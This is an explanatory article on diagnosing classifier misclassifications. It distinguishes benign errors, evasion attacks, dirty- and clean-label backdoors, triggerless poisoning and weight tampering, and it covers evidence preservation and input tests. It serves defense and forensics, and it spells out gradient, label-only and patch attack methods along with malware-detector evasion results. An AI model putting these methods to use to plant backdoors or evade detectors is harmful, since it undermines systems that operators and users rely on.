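# Evasion or poisoning: finding the cause of a misclassification

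## Three causes of the same wrong answer

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a file, to one of a fixed set of categories. Most classifiers now learn to do this from examples, and all of them sometimes choose the wrong category. Usually nobody intended the mistake, but sometimes an attacker caused it, mainly by manipulating either the input or the examples the classifier learned from. Research on such attacks, known as adversarial machine learning, mostly starts with a method of attack and studies the errors it produces. An investigator has to work backward to the cause from a misclassification event, meaning one input and the wrong label the classifier gave it.

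Suppose a car's camera photographs a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and the classifier labels the picture "Speed Limit 45". Researchers have caused almost exactly this error in two different ways. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier without tampering, then computed a pattern of black and white stickers and put it on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the label they wanted in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) instead corrupted the training, so that their classifier labelled stop signs correctly unless a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, was on the sign, in which case it labelled the sign as a speed limit.

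A misclassification can also happen without an attacker. Eykholt and colleagues' two classifiers mislabelled about 9% and 4% of ordinary test images before any attack. Real stop signs also carry graffiti, and the team shaped its stickers to resemble it so that passers-by would ignore them. The stickers in the photograph could therefore be vandalism, a computed attack or a planted signal, or they could be unrelated to the error.

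### How a label comes about

A neural network classifier is a mathematical function, written $F_\Theta(x)$. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. $\Theta$ stands for the network's parameters, also called weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. The function outputs a probability for each category. The category with the highest probability is the label, and that probability is the model's confidence. Running a finished model on a new input is called inference.

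The parameters come from training. The developer collects inputs $x_i$ with their correct labels $z_i$ and chooses a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label. Training then searches for the parameters that make the total loss as small as possible:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i)$$

In practice, the search finds good parameters but not the best ones. The developer measures the resulting model's accuracy on a validation set, which is labelled data held back from training.

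A label depends on the input $x$ and the parameters $\Theta$, and the parameters depend on the training data and the software that processed that data. An attacker can therefore cause a wrong label by changing $x$, by changing the training data so that training produces a different $\Theta$, by doing both, or by overwriting $\Theta$ directly.

### Definitions

A benign error is a misclassification that no attacker caused. Glare, an unusual camera angle or a type of sign missing from the training data can produce one. An accidental labelling mistake can too, so a mislabelled training example does not by itself prove poisoning.

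In an evasion attack, someone alters or builds an input to make a trained model misclassify it, without changing the model. Such an input is called an adversarial example. Attackers often compute the alteration from the model's parameters or from a substitute model that behaves similarly.

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the model makes the errors the attacker wants. Some poisoning severely reduces a model's accuracy. Gu and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker poisoned 10% of the training data and caused a chosen category to be misclassified 99% of the time. They note that a validation set would have exposed the damage. The forms relevant to a single puzzling error are more selective.

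A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that makes the model give a chosen label whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues explain the intuition with two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and one that looks for a sticker, which is the trigger. A final layer lets the sticker detector overrule the classifier. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer has specified the design, but training on poisoned examples teaches a single network both tasks, since doing both minimises the loss on those examples.

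Their formal definition has two conditions. The backdoored model must reach the accuracy that the customer demands on the validation set. And for every input containing the trigger, its label must differ from the label an honestly trained model would give:

$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

The first condition explains why routine acceptance testing misses backdoors. In the road-sign experiment, accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. The second condition is hard for an investigator to check because it compares the suspect model with a version trained without the backdoor, which usually does not exist.

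Backdoor attacks differ in whether the attacker mislabels the poisoned examples. In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them the wrong label, for example by putting a yellow square on stop signs and labeling them as speed limit signs. Anyone who looks at these images can see that the labels are wrong. In a clean-label backdoor, every label is correct. The attacker might put the yellow square on pictures of real speed limit signs so that the model learns to associate the square with that category. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US government's reference taxonomy of these attacks, notes that the clean-label version typically needs more poisoned examples but assumes a more realistic attacker. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database, but antivirus software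 assigns the label.

Triggerless poisoning makes the model misclassify one particular input, which the attacker leaves unmodified. An attacker who controls the labels can insert near-copies of the target with the wrong label. An attacker who doesn't can use feature collision. For example, the poisoned images might look to a person like ordinary speed limit signs, while their representation inside the network almost coincides with that of one chosen photograph of a stop sign. Training on them makes the model classify that photograph, unaltered, as a speed limit sign.

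### Where the distinction comes from

Evasion and poisoning differ in what the attacker can change. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) makes this distinction in an explicit model of the adversary. The attacker can modify test data, with or without limits, but cannot modify training data. A footnote classifies attacks on training data as a separate kind and refers readers to existing taxonomies. Both kinds of attack predate the paper. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion of spam filters to 2004 and the first known poisoning attack, on a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, to 2006.

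The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest final edition of that taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, on November 9, 2026. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions on a user's behalf, and is open for comment until December 18.

The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. It lists six capabilities: control of training data, model parameters, test data and source code; the ability to query the model; and "label limit", a restriction under which the attacker cannot set training labels. Evasion, backdoors and triggerless poisoning all count as integrity violations, because each forces the model to produce the attacker's preferred output. NIST often calls the trigger a "backdoor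 pattern", and triggerless poisoning falls under its term "targeted poisoning".

Vassilev and colleagues state that their NIST taxonomy excludes failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy. This leaves a gap for diagnosis, because an investigator who only asks which NIST category fits an error has already assumed an attack.

### What each cause requires and leaves behind

| Cause | What the attacker controls, and when | Trace in the input | Trace in the training data | Trace in the model |
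|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign error | No attacker | Nothing planted; perhaps blur, damage or rarity | Nothing planted; perhaps gaps or honest labelling mistakes | Ordinary weakness |
| Evasion attack | The input, after training | A computed or hand-made alteration | None | None |
| Dirty-label backdoor | Training examples and labels, before or during training; the input, at inference | The trigger | Examples with the trigger and a wrong label | A learned link from trigger to label |
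| Clean-label backdoor | Training examples but not their labels, before or during training; the input, at inference | The trigger | Altered examples with correct labels | A learned link from trigger to label |
| Triggerless poisoning | Training examples, sometimes with labels, before or during training | None | A few altered or mislabelled examples | A distortion around the chosen input |
| Tampering with weights or code | Stored parameters or training software, before inference | The trigger, if the tampering planted a backdoor | None | Parameters or structure that honest training would not have produced |

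Attacks during training and attacks after deployment are harder to separate in systems that keep learning after release, because an input classified today may become a training example next week. Attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail in an attempt to poison its spam filter, and others submitted variants of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues include both cases among the few documented real-world poisonings. In each, the attackers sent inputs to a deployed model and relied on its next update to learn from them.

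The suspects also differ. An evasion attacker only needs to be able to give the model an input. Knowing the parameters helps, but recent methods can succeed by querying the model, typically fewer than 1,000 times. A poisoner needs a way to change the training data, which points to data suppliers, labelling contractors and insiders. If the developer gathered the data from the open internet, many more people could have changed it.

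Evasion is hard to prove from the table alone, because both evasion and benign errors leave the training data and the model clean. If a search of the training data finds nothing, the cause could be either of these, or poisoning that the search missed. How strongly a clean result counts against poisoning depends on the search's error rates, which are usually measured by precision and recall. Suppose a training set contains 500 poisoned images, and a test flags 600 images, of which 450 are poisoned. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, is 450 out of 600, or 75%. Its recall, the share of poisoned images that it flags, is 450 out of 500, or 90%. A test with low precision puts innocent suppliers under suspicion. If recall is low, a clean result is almost no evidence that the data is clean. Detecting triggerless poisoning requires high recall, because it may involve only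 a handful of examples.

### A strange input does not prove evasion

A peculiar sticker on the sign could be part of either an evasion attack or a backdoor attack, because both need an altered input. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, and here controlling the test data means putting the trigger on the sign. Peeling the sticker off would restore the correct label in either case, so that experiment is worth doing but does not show which attack occurred.

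The pattern's appearance is weak evidence of the cause. Gu and colleagues note that an evasion attacker facing an honest network has to use whatever sticker pattern happens to fool it, while a backdoor attacker can choose the trigger freely and make it less noticeable. A plain yellow square that reliably flips the label therefore looks more like a trigger than like the output of an optimisation. A careful examiner would not rely on this, however, because real evasion attacks are often crude. Vassilev and colleagues report a case in which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

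Nor does an ordinary-looking input clear the training data. It is what triggerless poisoning predicts, as well as what a benign error predicts.

### Tampering with the model or its code

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the training data. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a dishonest company that trains models for others and can change the learning settings or set the parameters by hand. Vassilev and colleagues call control of the parameters "model poisoning" and describe further variants, including malicious changes to the network's structure and manipulation of the random numbers used in training. The resulting model may behave just like one trained on poisoned data, so finding a backdoor is not enough to blame the data supplier.

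Training again on the same data and comparing the parameters can help check for such tampering, but a mismatch proves little unless the developer recorded the random settings. Training involves randomness, so two runs can end with different parameters even without tampering.

### What turns on the answer

If poisoned data caused the error, the operator removes the bad examples from the training set, stops taking data from whoever supplied them, and retrains the model. Blocking inputs that contain the known trigger helps in the meantime but leaves the backdoor in the model.

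If the cause was evasion, dropping the supplier penalises a company that did nothing wrong, and retraining on the remaining data will probably leave the model just as easy to fool. The useful measures are filtering inputs and hardening the model, for example by adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the few defences that have remained effective, though it usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs. A benign error needs a more ordinary fix, such as training on more pictures of the kind the model gets wrong.

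If the cause is tampering, retraining helps only after the operator has replaced the compromised part. A malicious script will plant the same backdoor again even when it runs on clean data. Light retraining of a compromised model may not remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier of US signs to recognise Swedish ones, as a customer who had downloaded it might do. The new model still performed 25% worse on average whenever the trigger appeared. In such a case, the fault lies with whoever tampered with the model before the retraining, not with anyone who handled the Swedish data.

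A mistaken finding of poisoning tends to be discovered because the accused supplier has money, reputation and perhaps legal duties at stake and will contest it. But a mistaken finding of evasion can go unnoticed for a long time, because the operator filters out the stickers and the model keeps passing its validation tests. The attacker still has a backdoor that works with any version of the trigger the filter misses.

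## How a crafted input fools a cleanly trained model

Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small, while an evasion attacker adjusts one input to make it large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a maximisation. In the notation used above, with $z$ for the correct label:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x+\delta), z)$$

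Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label $t$ and minimises the loss on $t$ instead. The formula does not include the training data, so the attack does not require any fault in that data.

To define $S$, researchers need a measure of how large a change is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual ones. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. A standard limit in image research is an $L_\infty$ change of 8/255, so each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) defines "imperceptible" by limits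 of this kind, but Carlini and Wagner point out that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

### Many small changes add up

A classifier much simpler than a neural network shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose it takes a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed limit sign". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph of a stop sign scores +0.50.

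The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes reduces the score by only about 0.0003, but there are 3,072 of them and they all push the same way:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

The score falls to about −0.46 and the label flips, although no colour value has moved by more than about 3% of its range.

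Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

which is one standard deviation. Flipping the label would take a shift of almost 29 standard deviations.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a linear model's score. If the model has $n$ inputs, the average weight has size $m$ and no input may move by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs while the largest single change stays the same. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Moving each pixel by a quarter of its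 range against the model raised the error rate to 99%.

Now suppose that someone poisoned the training data, which changed one of the weights from −0.01 to −1, and that this weight belongs to a corner value that is 0 in ordinary photographs. Those photographs score exactly as before, because −1 times 0 is 0. The attacker's trigger is to raise that value to 1.

| Photograph | Score, clean model | Score, poisoned model |
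|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Every input moved by 8/255 against the clean model's weights | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| One input raised from 0 to 1 | +0.49 | −0.50 |

The crafted photograph fools both the clean and the poisoned model, while the trigger fools only the poisoned one. An investigator can therefore test a puzzling input on a clean twin, a second model with the same design and training procedure but built without the suspect data. If the input also fools the twin, the suspect data was not necessary for the error. The suspect model could still be poisoned, though, because poisoned models are also open to evasion.

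The test for telling evasion from poisoning is less clear-cut on real networks, because some patterns act like triggers on models that nobody poisoned, and an adversarial example built for one network may fail on another.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but it has a local equivalent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can compute this one too. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the loss:

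$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x), z)\big)$$

On a linear model this is exactly the attack in the worked example. On a network it is only an approximation, but it often works well. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues made one of their networks for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. High confidence is therefore no evidence against an attack. They also found that a step about as small as an 8-bit image can record changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, gave to a picture.

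Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit, takes a small step of size $\alpha$ and, if the result has left the permitted region, moves it back to the nearest permitted point:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x^k), z))\big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for that last correction. Repeated steps matter because the gradient changes as the image changes. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network they had trained to resist such attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly the same. They took this as a sign that no method relying on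 gradients alone would do much better.

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$. A label jumps abruptly from one category to another, which gives a gradient method nothing to follow, so they replaced the requirement with a penalty that changes gradually:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} s_i(x+\delta) - s_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

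Here $s_i$ is the network's raw score for category $i$, before conversion to probabilities. The penalty shrinks as the score for category $t$ approaches the highest score among the other categories. Setting $\kappa$ above zero makes the search continue until $s_t$ exceeds every other score by a margin, so the network makes the mistake with more confidence. The constant $c$ balances keeping the change small against causing the misclassification, and a binary search finds a suitable value.

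Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the penalty, and the best needed changes about a third the size of the worst. They designed the attack partly to test defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network on its own probability outputs, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image. Against one large photograph classifier, it needed to change only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. Nobody could see that difference, and it might be lost if the file were saved again in a compressed format.

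### Attacks that need only the label

All of these methods need the model's parameters, which few outsiders have. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final label. It starts from an image that the model already labels as the attacker wants, which for a targeted attack could be a real photograph of a speed limit sign. The attacker takes a random sideways step, then a small step toward the stop sign photograph, and keeps the result only if the label is still "speed limit sign". After many repetitions, the image looks like the stop sign, but the model still labels it "speed limit sign".

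The attack by Brendel and colleagues finds changes about as small as those of the gradient methods. On VGG-19, another photograph classifier, the median squared change per value was $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, against $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ for Carlini and Wagner's attack and $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ for DeepFool, another gradient method. Without access to the models' internals, Brendel and colleagues also used the attack on two commercial models that recognised brands and celebrities.

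The Boundary Attack discards every step that fails, which wastes queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures too. Their method first finds an image on the boundary between two labels. It then tries $B$ tiny nudges in random directions $u_b$ and records $\phi = +1$ if the model gives the wrong label and $\phi = -1$ if it does not. The average

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_k + \eta u_b)\, u_b$$

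where $\eta$ is the size of the nudge, points approximately along the gradient. The attacker steps that way, uses a binary search between the new image and the original to return to the boundary, and starts again. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such attacks, describes HopSkipJump as producing smaller changes than the Boundary Attack and succeeding more often.

Attacks of this kind leave traces outside the image, because the attacker has to send the model a long series of nearly identical inputs. Chen and colleagues note that a service could treat such a series as fraud and block it. If the operator kept logs, an investigator may find the series there even when the final image offers no clues. The absence of such a series is weaker evidence, since an attacker who knows the model's parameters or has a good substitute model can craft the image elsewhere.

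### Patches and stickers

An attacker who wants to fool a camera cannot set every pixel. The alteration has to fit on a physical object and keep working as the angle, distance and light change. The usual solution is to restrict the change to one area, allow it to be as large as necessary there, and maximise the average loss over many simulated views:

$$\max_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(T_j(x + M \odot \delta)), z\big)$$

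$M$ is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the change value by value, and each $T_j$ simulates one viewing condition. Eykholt and colleagues used a similar method to compute their stop sign stickers.

The linear classifier also shows why a patch works. A patch over 5% of the photograph covers about 154 inputs. If the attacker moves each by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the score drops by about 0.77, from +0.50 to −0.27. The attacker has to compute a change for each of those inputs, whereas the planted trigger needed a change to only one.

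Researchers keep adversarial changes small by convention, but evasion doesn't require it. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines adversarial examples without limiting how far they may differ from a normal input. Goodfellow's example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, taken deliberately to confuse a classifier, which tagged it only as "material". He calls the game of small changes a toy problem that is useful for basic research but mostly irrelevant to practical security. The limit is largely there to avoid relabeling, since a picture that differs only slightly from one of a stop sign must still show a stop sign.

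### Why honest training leaves the weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier above. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. Researchers had first attributed the vulnerability to the networks' complexity, since a highly irregular function that had overfitted its training data might contain scattered pockets of wrong answers.

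Several of their experiments support this. A single straight step is often enough to fool a network, and the wrong label usually persists if the attacker goes further in the same direction, which would be odd if the errors lay in small pockets. A group of twelve separately trained networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples built against it, even though averaging their outputs should have reduced the effect of individual quirks. Training on random noise barely helped, as the cancellation in the worked example would predict. Error rates on adversarial examples stayed at 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. A very different kind of network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned point, still made many errors, but its average confidence in them was just 1.2%. Carlini and Wagner measured the scores directly and found that the target category's raw score rose almost linearly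 along the line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

Other evidence counts against the theory. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the pieces within which a network is exactly linear. An original image and its adversarial version lay in different pieces, and a path in the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the theory's basic assumption. That seems too strong if the assumption is only approximate, because a path made of many short straight segments can still rise fairly steadily, as Carlini and Wagner's measurement suggests. But the finding rules out the literal version, in which the network acts as one linear function around each image. Mądry and colleagues also found successful changes that pointed partly against the original gradient, which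 a purely linear account cannot explain.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes another explanation: photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the category, but people do not notice or use them. Training rewards accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with shapes and colours. An attacker can then alter the faint patterns without changing anything a person would notice.

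To test whether adversarial changes carry useful information, researchers slightly altered training photographs until an existing network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the pictures to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". To a person, almost the whole training set would look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It must have learned something true about cats from the faint alterations, because the pictures labelled "cat" mostly showed other things. The experiment shows that some adversarial changes carry useful information, but not that all of them do.

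The two explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains how tiny changes can add up, and predictive patterns explain why the network is sensitive to certain directions. Neither involves a dishonest supplier or a faulty training set, so a model's vulnerability to evasion is no reason to suspect its data.

### Transfer between models

Christian Szegedy's team, which introduced the term "adversarial example", reported in 2013 that an example built for one model often fools others. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that this happens even when the models have different designs or were trained on sets with no examples in common, and that the models often agree on the wrong label. Particular bad examples in the first model's training set can't easily explain the error when the second model was trained on a separate set.

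Both explanations predict transfer, meaning that an input crafted to fool one model can also fool another. If two networks learn the same predictive patterns, altering those patterns should mislead both. The linear view holds that networks trained for the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by building examples against a deep network and giving them to two simpler models. When both the deep network and a linear model were wrong, they assigned the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The other simpler model, a less linear network with local units, matched the deep network's wrong label in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

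Because adversarial examples can transfer between models, an attacker may never have had access to the model that failed. They can train a substitute, build adversarial examples against it and hope that these also fool the target. Using several substitutes improves the odds. Liu and colleagues built images to fool four photograph classifiers at once. In their results, which Goodfellow reproduces, a fifth classifier not used to build the images labelled between 0% and 6% of them correctly.

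Transfer also determines how reliable the clean twin test is. When Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD directly on their defended CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0%. When they built the examples on an independently trained copy, accuracy fell only to 64.2%. Examples built on a copy without the defensive training lowered it only to 86.0%. A twin therefore has to match the suspect model in defensive training as well as design, or genuine adversarial examples may fail on it and look like triggers.

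An investigator can estimate how often evasion attacks transfer to the twin by building new adversarial examples against the suspect model and counting how many also fool the twin. Suppose 60 out of 100 do. The puzzling input would then fail to fool the twin in about 40% of evasion attacks and nearly all backdoor attacks, so a failure multiplies the odds of a backdoor over evasion by only about 2.5. If the input does fool the twin, that is much stronger evidence against a backdoor, because a planted trigger should rarely work on a model that never learned it. This calculation assumes that the attacker's methods resemble the investigator's. An example built to fool many models would transfer more often.

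### How robust the best models are

Researchers measure resistance to evasion by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image up to a set limit. The standard test is AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with PGD reached about 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack, with changes of up to 8/255.

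Defended models have improved since then but are still far from safe. *VanillaBench* (2026), a July 2026 comparison of defended models, reports robust accuracies of 27% to 64% under AutoAttack for the same photographs and limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 43.21% to 70.69% for ten models from a public leaderboard. In both papers, attacks can make even the best model fail on roughly a third of the images. Less elaborate defences do worse. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests recent add-on methods on a mid-sized network and finds robust accuracies of about 50%.

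Defending models that classify larger photographs has not proved any easier. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, VanillaBench finds robust accuracies of 26% to 64%, even though the limit there is only 4/255. In direct comparisons on CIFAR-10, defended models were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images than undefended models of the same design. The features explanation would predict this loss, because a defended model has to give up patterns that are useful but easy to alter.

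All these numbers depend on the limit used in the test. With a small $L_2$ limit instead of the $L_\infty$ one, the best CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* reaches 87.28%. None of the tests covers stickers, odd camera angles or apples in mesh bags. An operator who argues that a defended model could not have fallen to evasion can cite these numbers only if the disputed input lies within the limits of the test, and even then a failure is quite possible.

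### Evasion in malware detection

Outside images, an attacker usually cannot change every value a little. A malicious program, for example, must still work after it is altered, and changing one byte in the wrong place can break it. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) compares several tools designed to alter Windows programs without breaking them. Some write computed bytes into unused space or add content from harmless programs. Another, MAB-Malware, tries modifications until the detector no longer flags the program, then removes the unnecessary ones.

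They ran the tools against two detectors, a neural network called MalConv and one built from decision trees. Across eight combinations of tool and detector, the detectors classified between 36% and 93% of the altered malicious files as harmless. The two most successful combinations, both against MalConv, reached 90% to 93%. One of them used a tool that alters only part of the MS-DOS header, which Windows programs keep for compatibility with older systems. Kozák and Jureček describe earlier work that found MalConv had learned to rely on this header. This fits the features explanation well, because the header helped to predict the label in the training data but has little to do with what a program does today.

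These rates are for files tested on the detector they were built to fool, which is the easiest case for the attacker. Commercial antivirus programs are harder to fool. In earlier experiments that Kozák and Jureček cite, MAB-Malware evaded them 48.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for MalConv.

They also reversed the attack, altering harmless programs so that the detectors would flag them as malware. Success rates ranged from 16% to nearly 98%. An antivirus company that receives a complaint about such a file would probably treat it as an ordinary false alarm. It could easily check whether someone had altered the file by comparing it with the software maker's original.

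## Preserving the evidence and examining the input

Evidence about a misclassification can disappear within days, even if nobody tries to hide it. Operators update models, services clear their logs, and websites that supplied training images change or close. An investigator should therefore copy everything first and run the tests on the copies.

### What to save

The most urgent item is the query log, the service's record of the inputs it received and the answers it gave. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, describe a system that searches recent queries for attacks, and they expect its operator to erase the stored data every day or two. Other items usually last longer:

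- The original input file, byte for byte. A screenshot or a recompressed copy may have lost a very small alteration.
- The physical object, if there is one. A stop sign that a crew has cleaned is no longer evidence.
- The array of numbers that reached the model after preprocessing, which usually means cropping, resizing and rescaling. An attacker can build an image that shows one thing at full size and another after resizing.
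- The model's full output. The probabilities show whether the error was a near tie or a confident mistake.
- The model file, with the preprocessing code, the software versions and the type of hardware.
- A snapshot of the training data and its provenance records, which state who supplied each example, who labelled it and when. Without the snapshot nobody can test the data for poison, and without the records nobody can connect a bad example to a supplier.
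- The training code, its random settings and any copies of the model from earlier stages of training.
- A few hundred ordinary inputs from the same source, because several of the tests below need them for comparison.

The investigator should also compute a cryptographic hash of each file. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so another party can later use it to check that the copies are genuine.

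### Replaying the event

The investigator first runs the saved array through the saved model, then runs the original file through the saved preprocessing, and finally sends the file to the live service.

If the saved array does not reproduce the wrong label, the most likely explanations are a wrong model file and a difference in arithmetic. Processors round numbers and may add them in different orders, so the same model can give slightly different probabilities on different hardware. Rounding could explain a fall in the wrong label's probability from 51% to 49%, but a fall from 98% to 3% almost certainly means that the model or the input differs from the one in the original event.

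If the array reproduces the error and the original file does not, the preprocessing has changed. Two versions of an image library may decompress or resize the same photograph differently.

If both reproduce the error but the live service now gives the right label, someone has probably updated the model. A company that offers a model over the internet can replace it under the same name without telling its customers. Customers can detect such updates by regularly submitting a fixed set of inputs and comparing the probabilities. The new model's correct answer does not explain why the old one made the error.

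An error that vanishes after a tiny numerical change is mild evidence against a backdoor, because a strong trigger usually moves the input well past the boundary between two labels. An attacker who looks for the smallest successful change ends up with an image right beside the boundary, where rounding or recompression can restore the correct label. Ambiguous photographs can lie near a boundary too.

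### Tests that change the input

Once the error reproduces reliably, the investigator can alter the input and see what happens to the label.

| Test | Evasion attack | Backdoor | Benign error | Where the predictions overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with an unaltered original | A faint overall change, or a patch | The trigger | No planted change | Some triggers are faint and cover the whole image |
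| Apply mild transformations | The label often reverts | The label usually persists | Either | Stickers built to survive changes of view persist too |
| Blend with other images | The label varies | The label persists | The label varies | Universal patches persist; some triggers do not |
| Paste the suspicious part onto other inputs | Usually little effect | The other inputs get the same wrong label | Usually little effect | Universal patches and natural backdoors also spread |
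| Count the PGD steps needed to change the label | Few, if the attacker stopped at the boundary | Many | Usually few | An attacker can build an example that takes more steps to undo |

A universal patch is a pattern that an attacker computes to fool a model on many images. It causes most of the confusion in the table. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) classes it as evasion because it affects only inference, but one patch works on many inputs, which is also the most recognisable property of a trigger.

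### Comparing the input with its original

The sender or a software maker may still have the original image, or it may survive in an earlier frame from the same camera. Subtracting one image from the other shows what changed, but the shape of the change is not enough to identify the cause. A backdoor trigger can be a patch, a fixed pattern blended over the whole picture or a distortion that varies from image to image, so a faint, widespread difference could come from either a backdoor or evasion.

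If the input is identical to its original, evasion is unlikely. The remaining explanations are triggerless poisoning and benign error, and only tests of the training data can tell them apart.

An unedited photograph can contain a trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes a backdoor in which hats pushed an ImageNet classifier toward the label "cat", so an ordinary photo of a dog in a hat could activate it. The paper also gives the tennis ball as a trigger that occurs naturally in ImageNet, without an attacker. It concludes that trigger detection is ill-defined without further assumptions, because a planted pattern may be no different from an ordinary feature of the data. Someone can also build a deceptive scene, like Goodfellow's apple in a mesh bag, which leaves no original image for comparison.

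### Transforming and masking

An alteration computed for one exact array of pixels often stops working after a mild transformation, such as recompressing the file, blurring it slightly, shifting it by a few pixels or photographing the object again from another angle. Triggers tend to survive these transformations better, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* lists their resistance to changes of viewpoint and lighting as a difference from adversarial examples. The difference disappears when an evasion attacker optimises over many simulated views, as Eykholt and colleagues did for their stop sign stickers.

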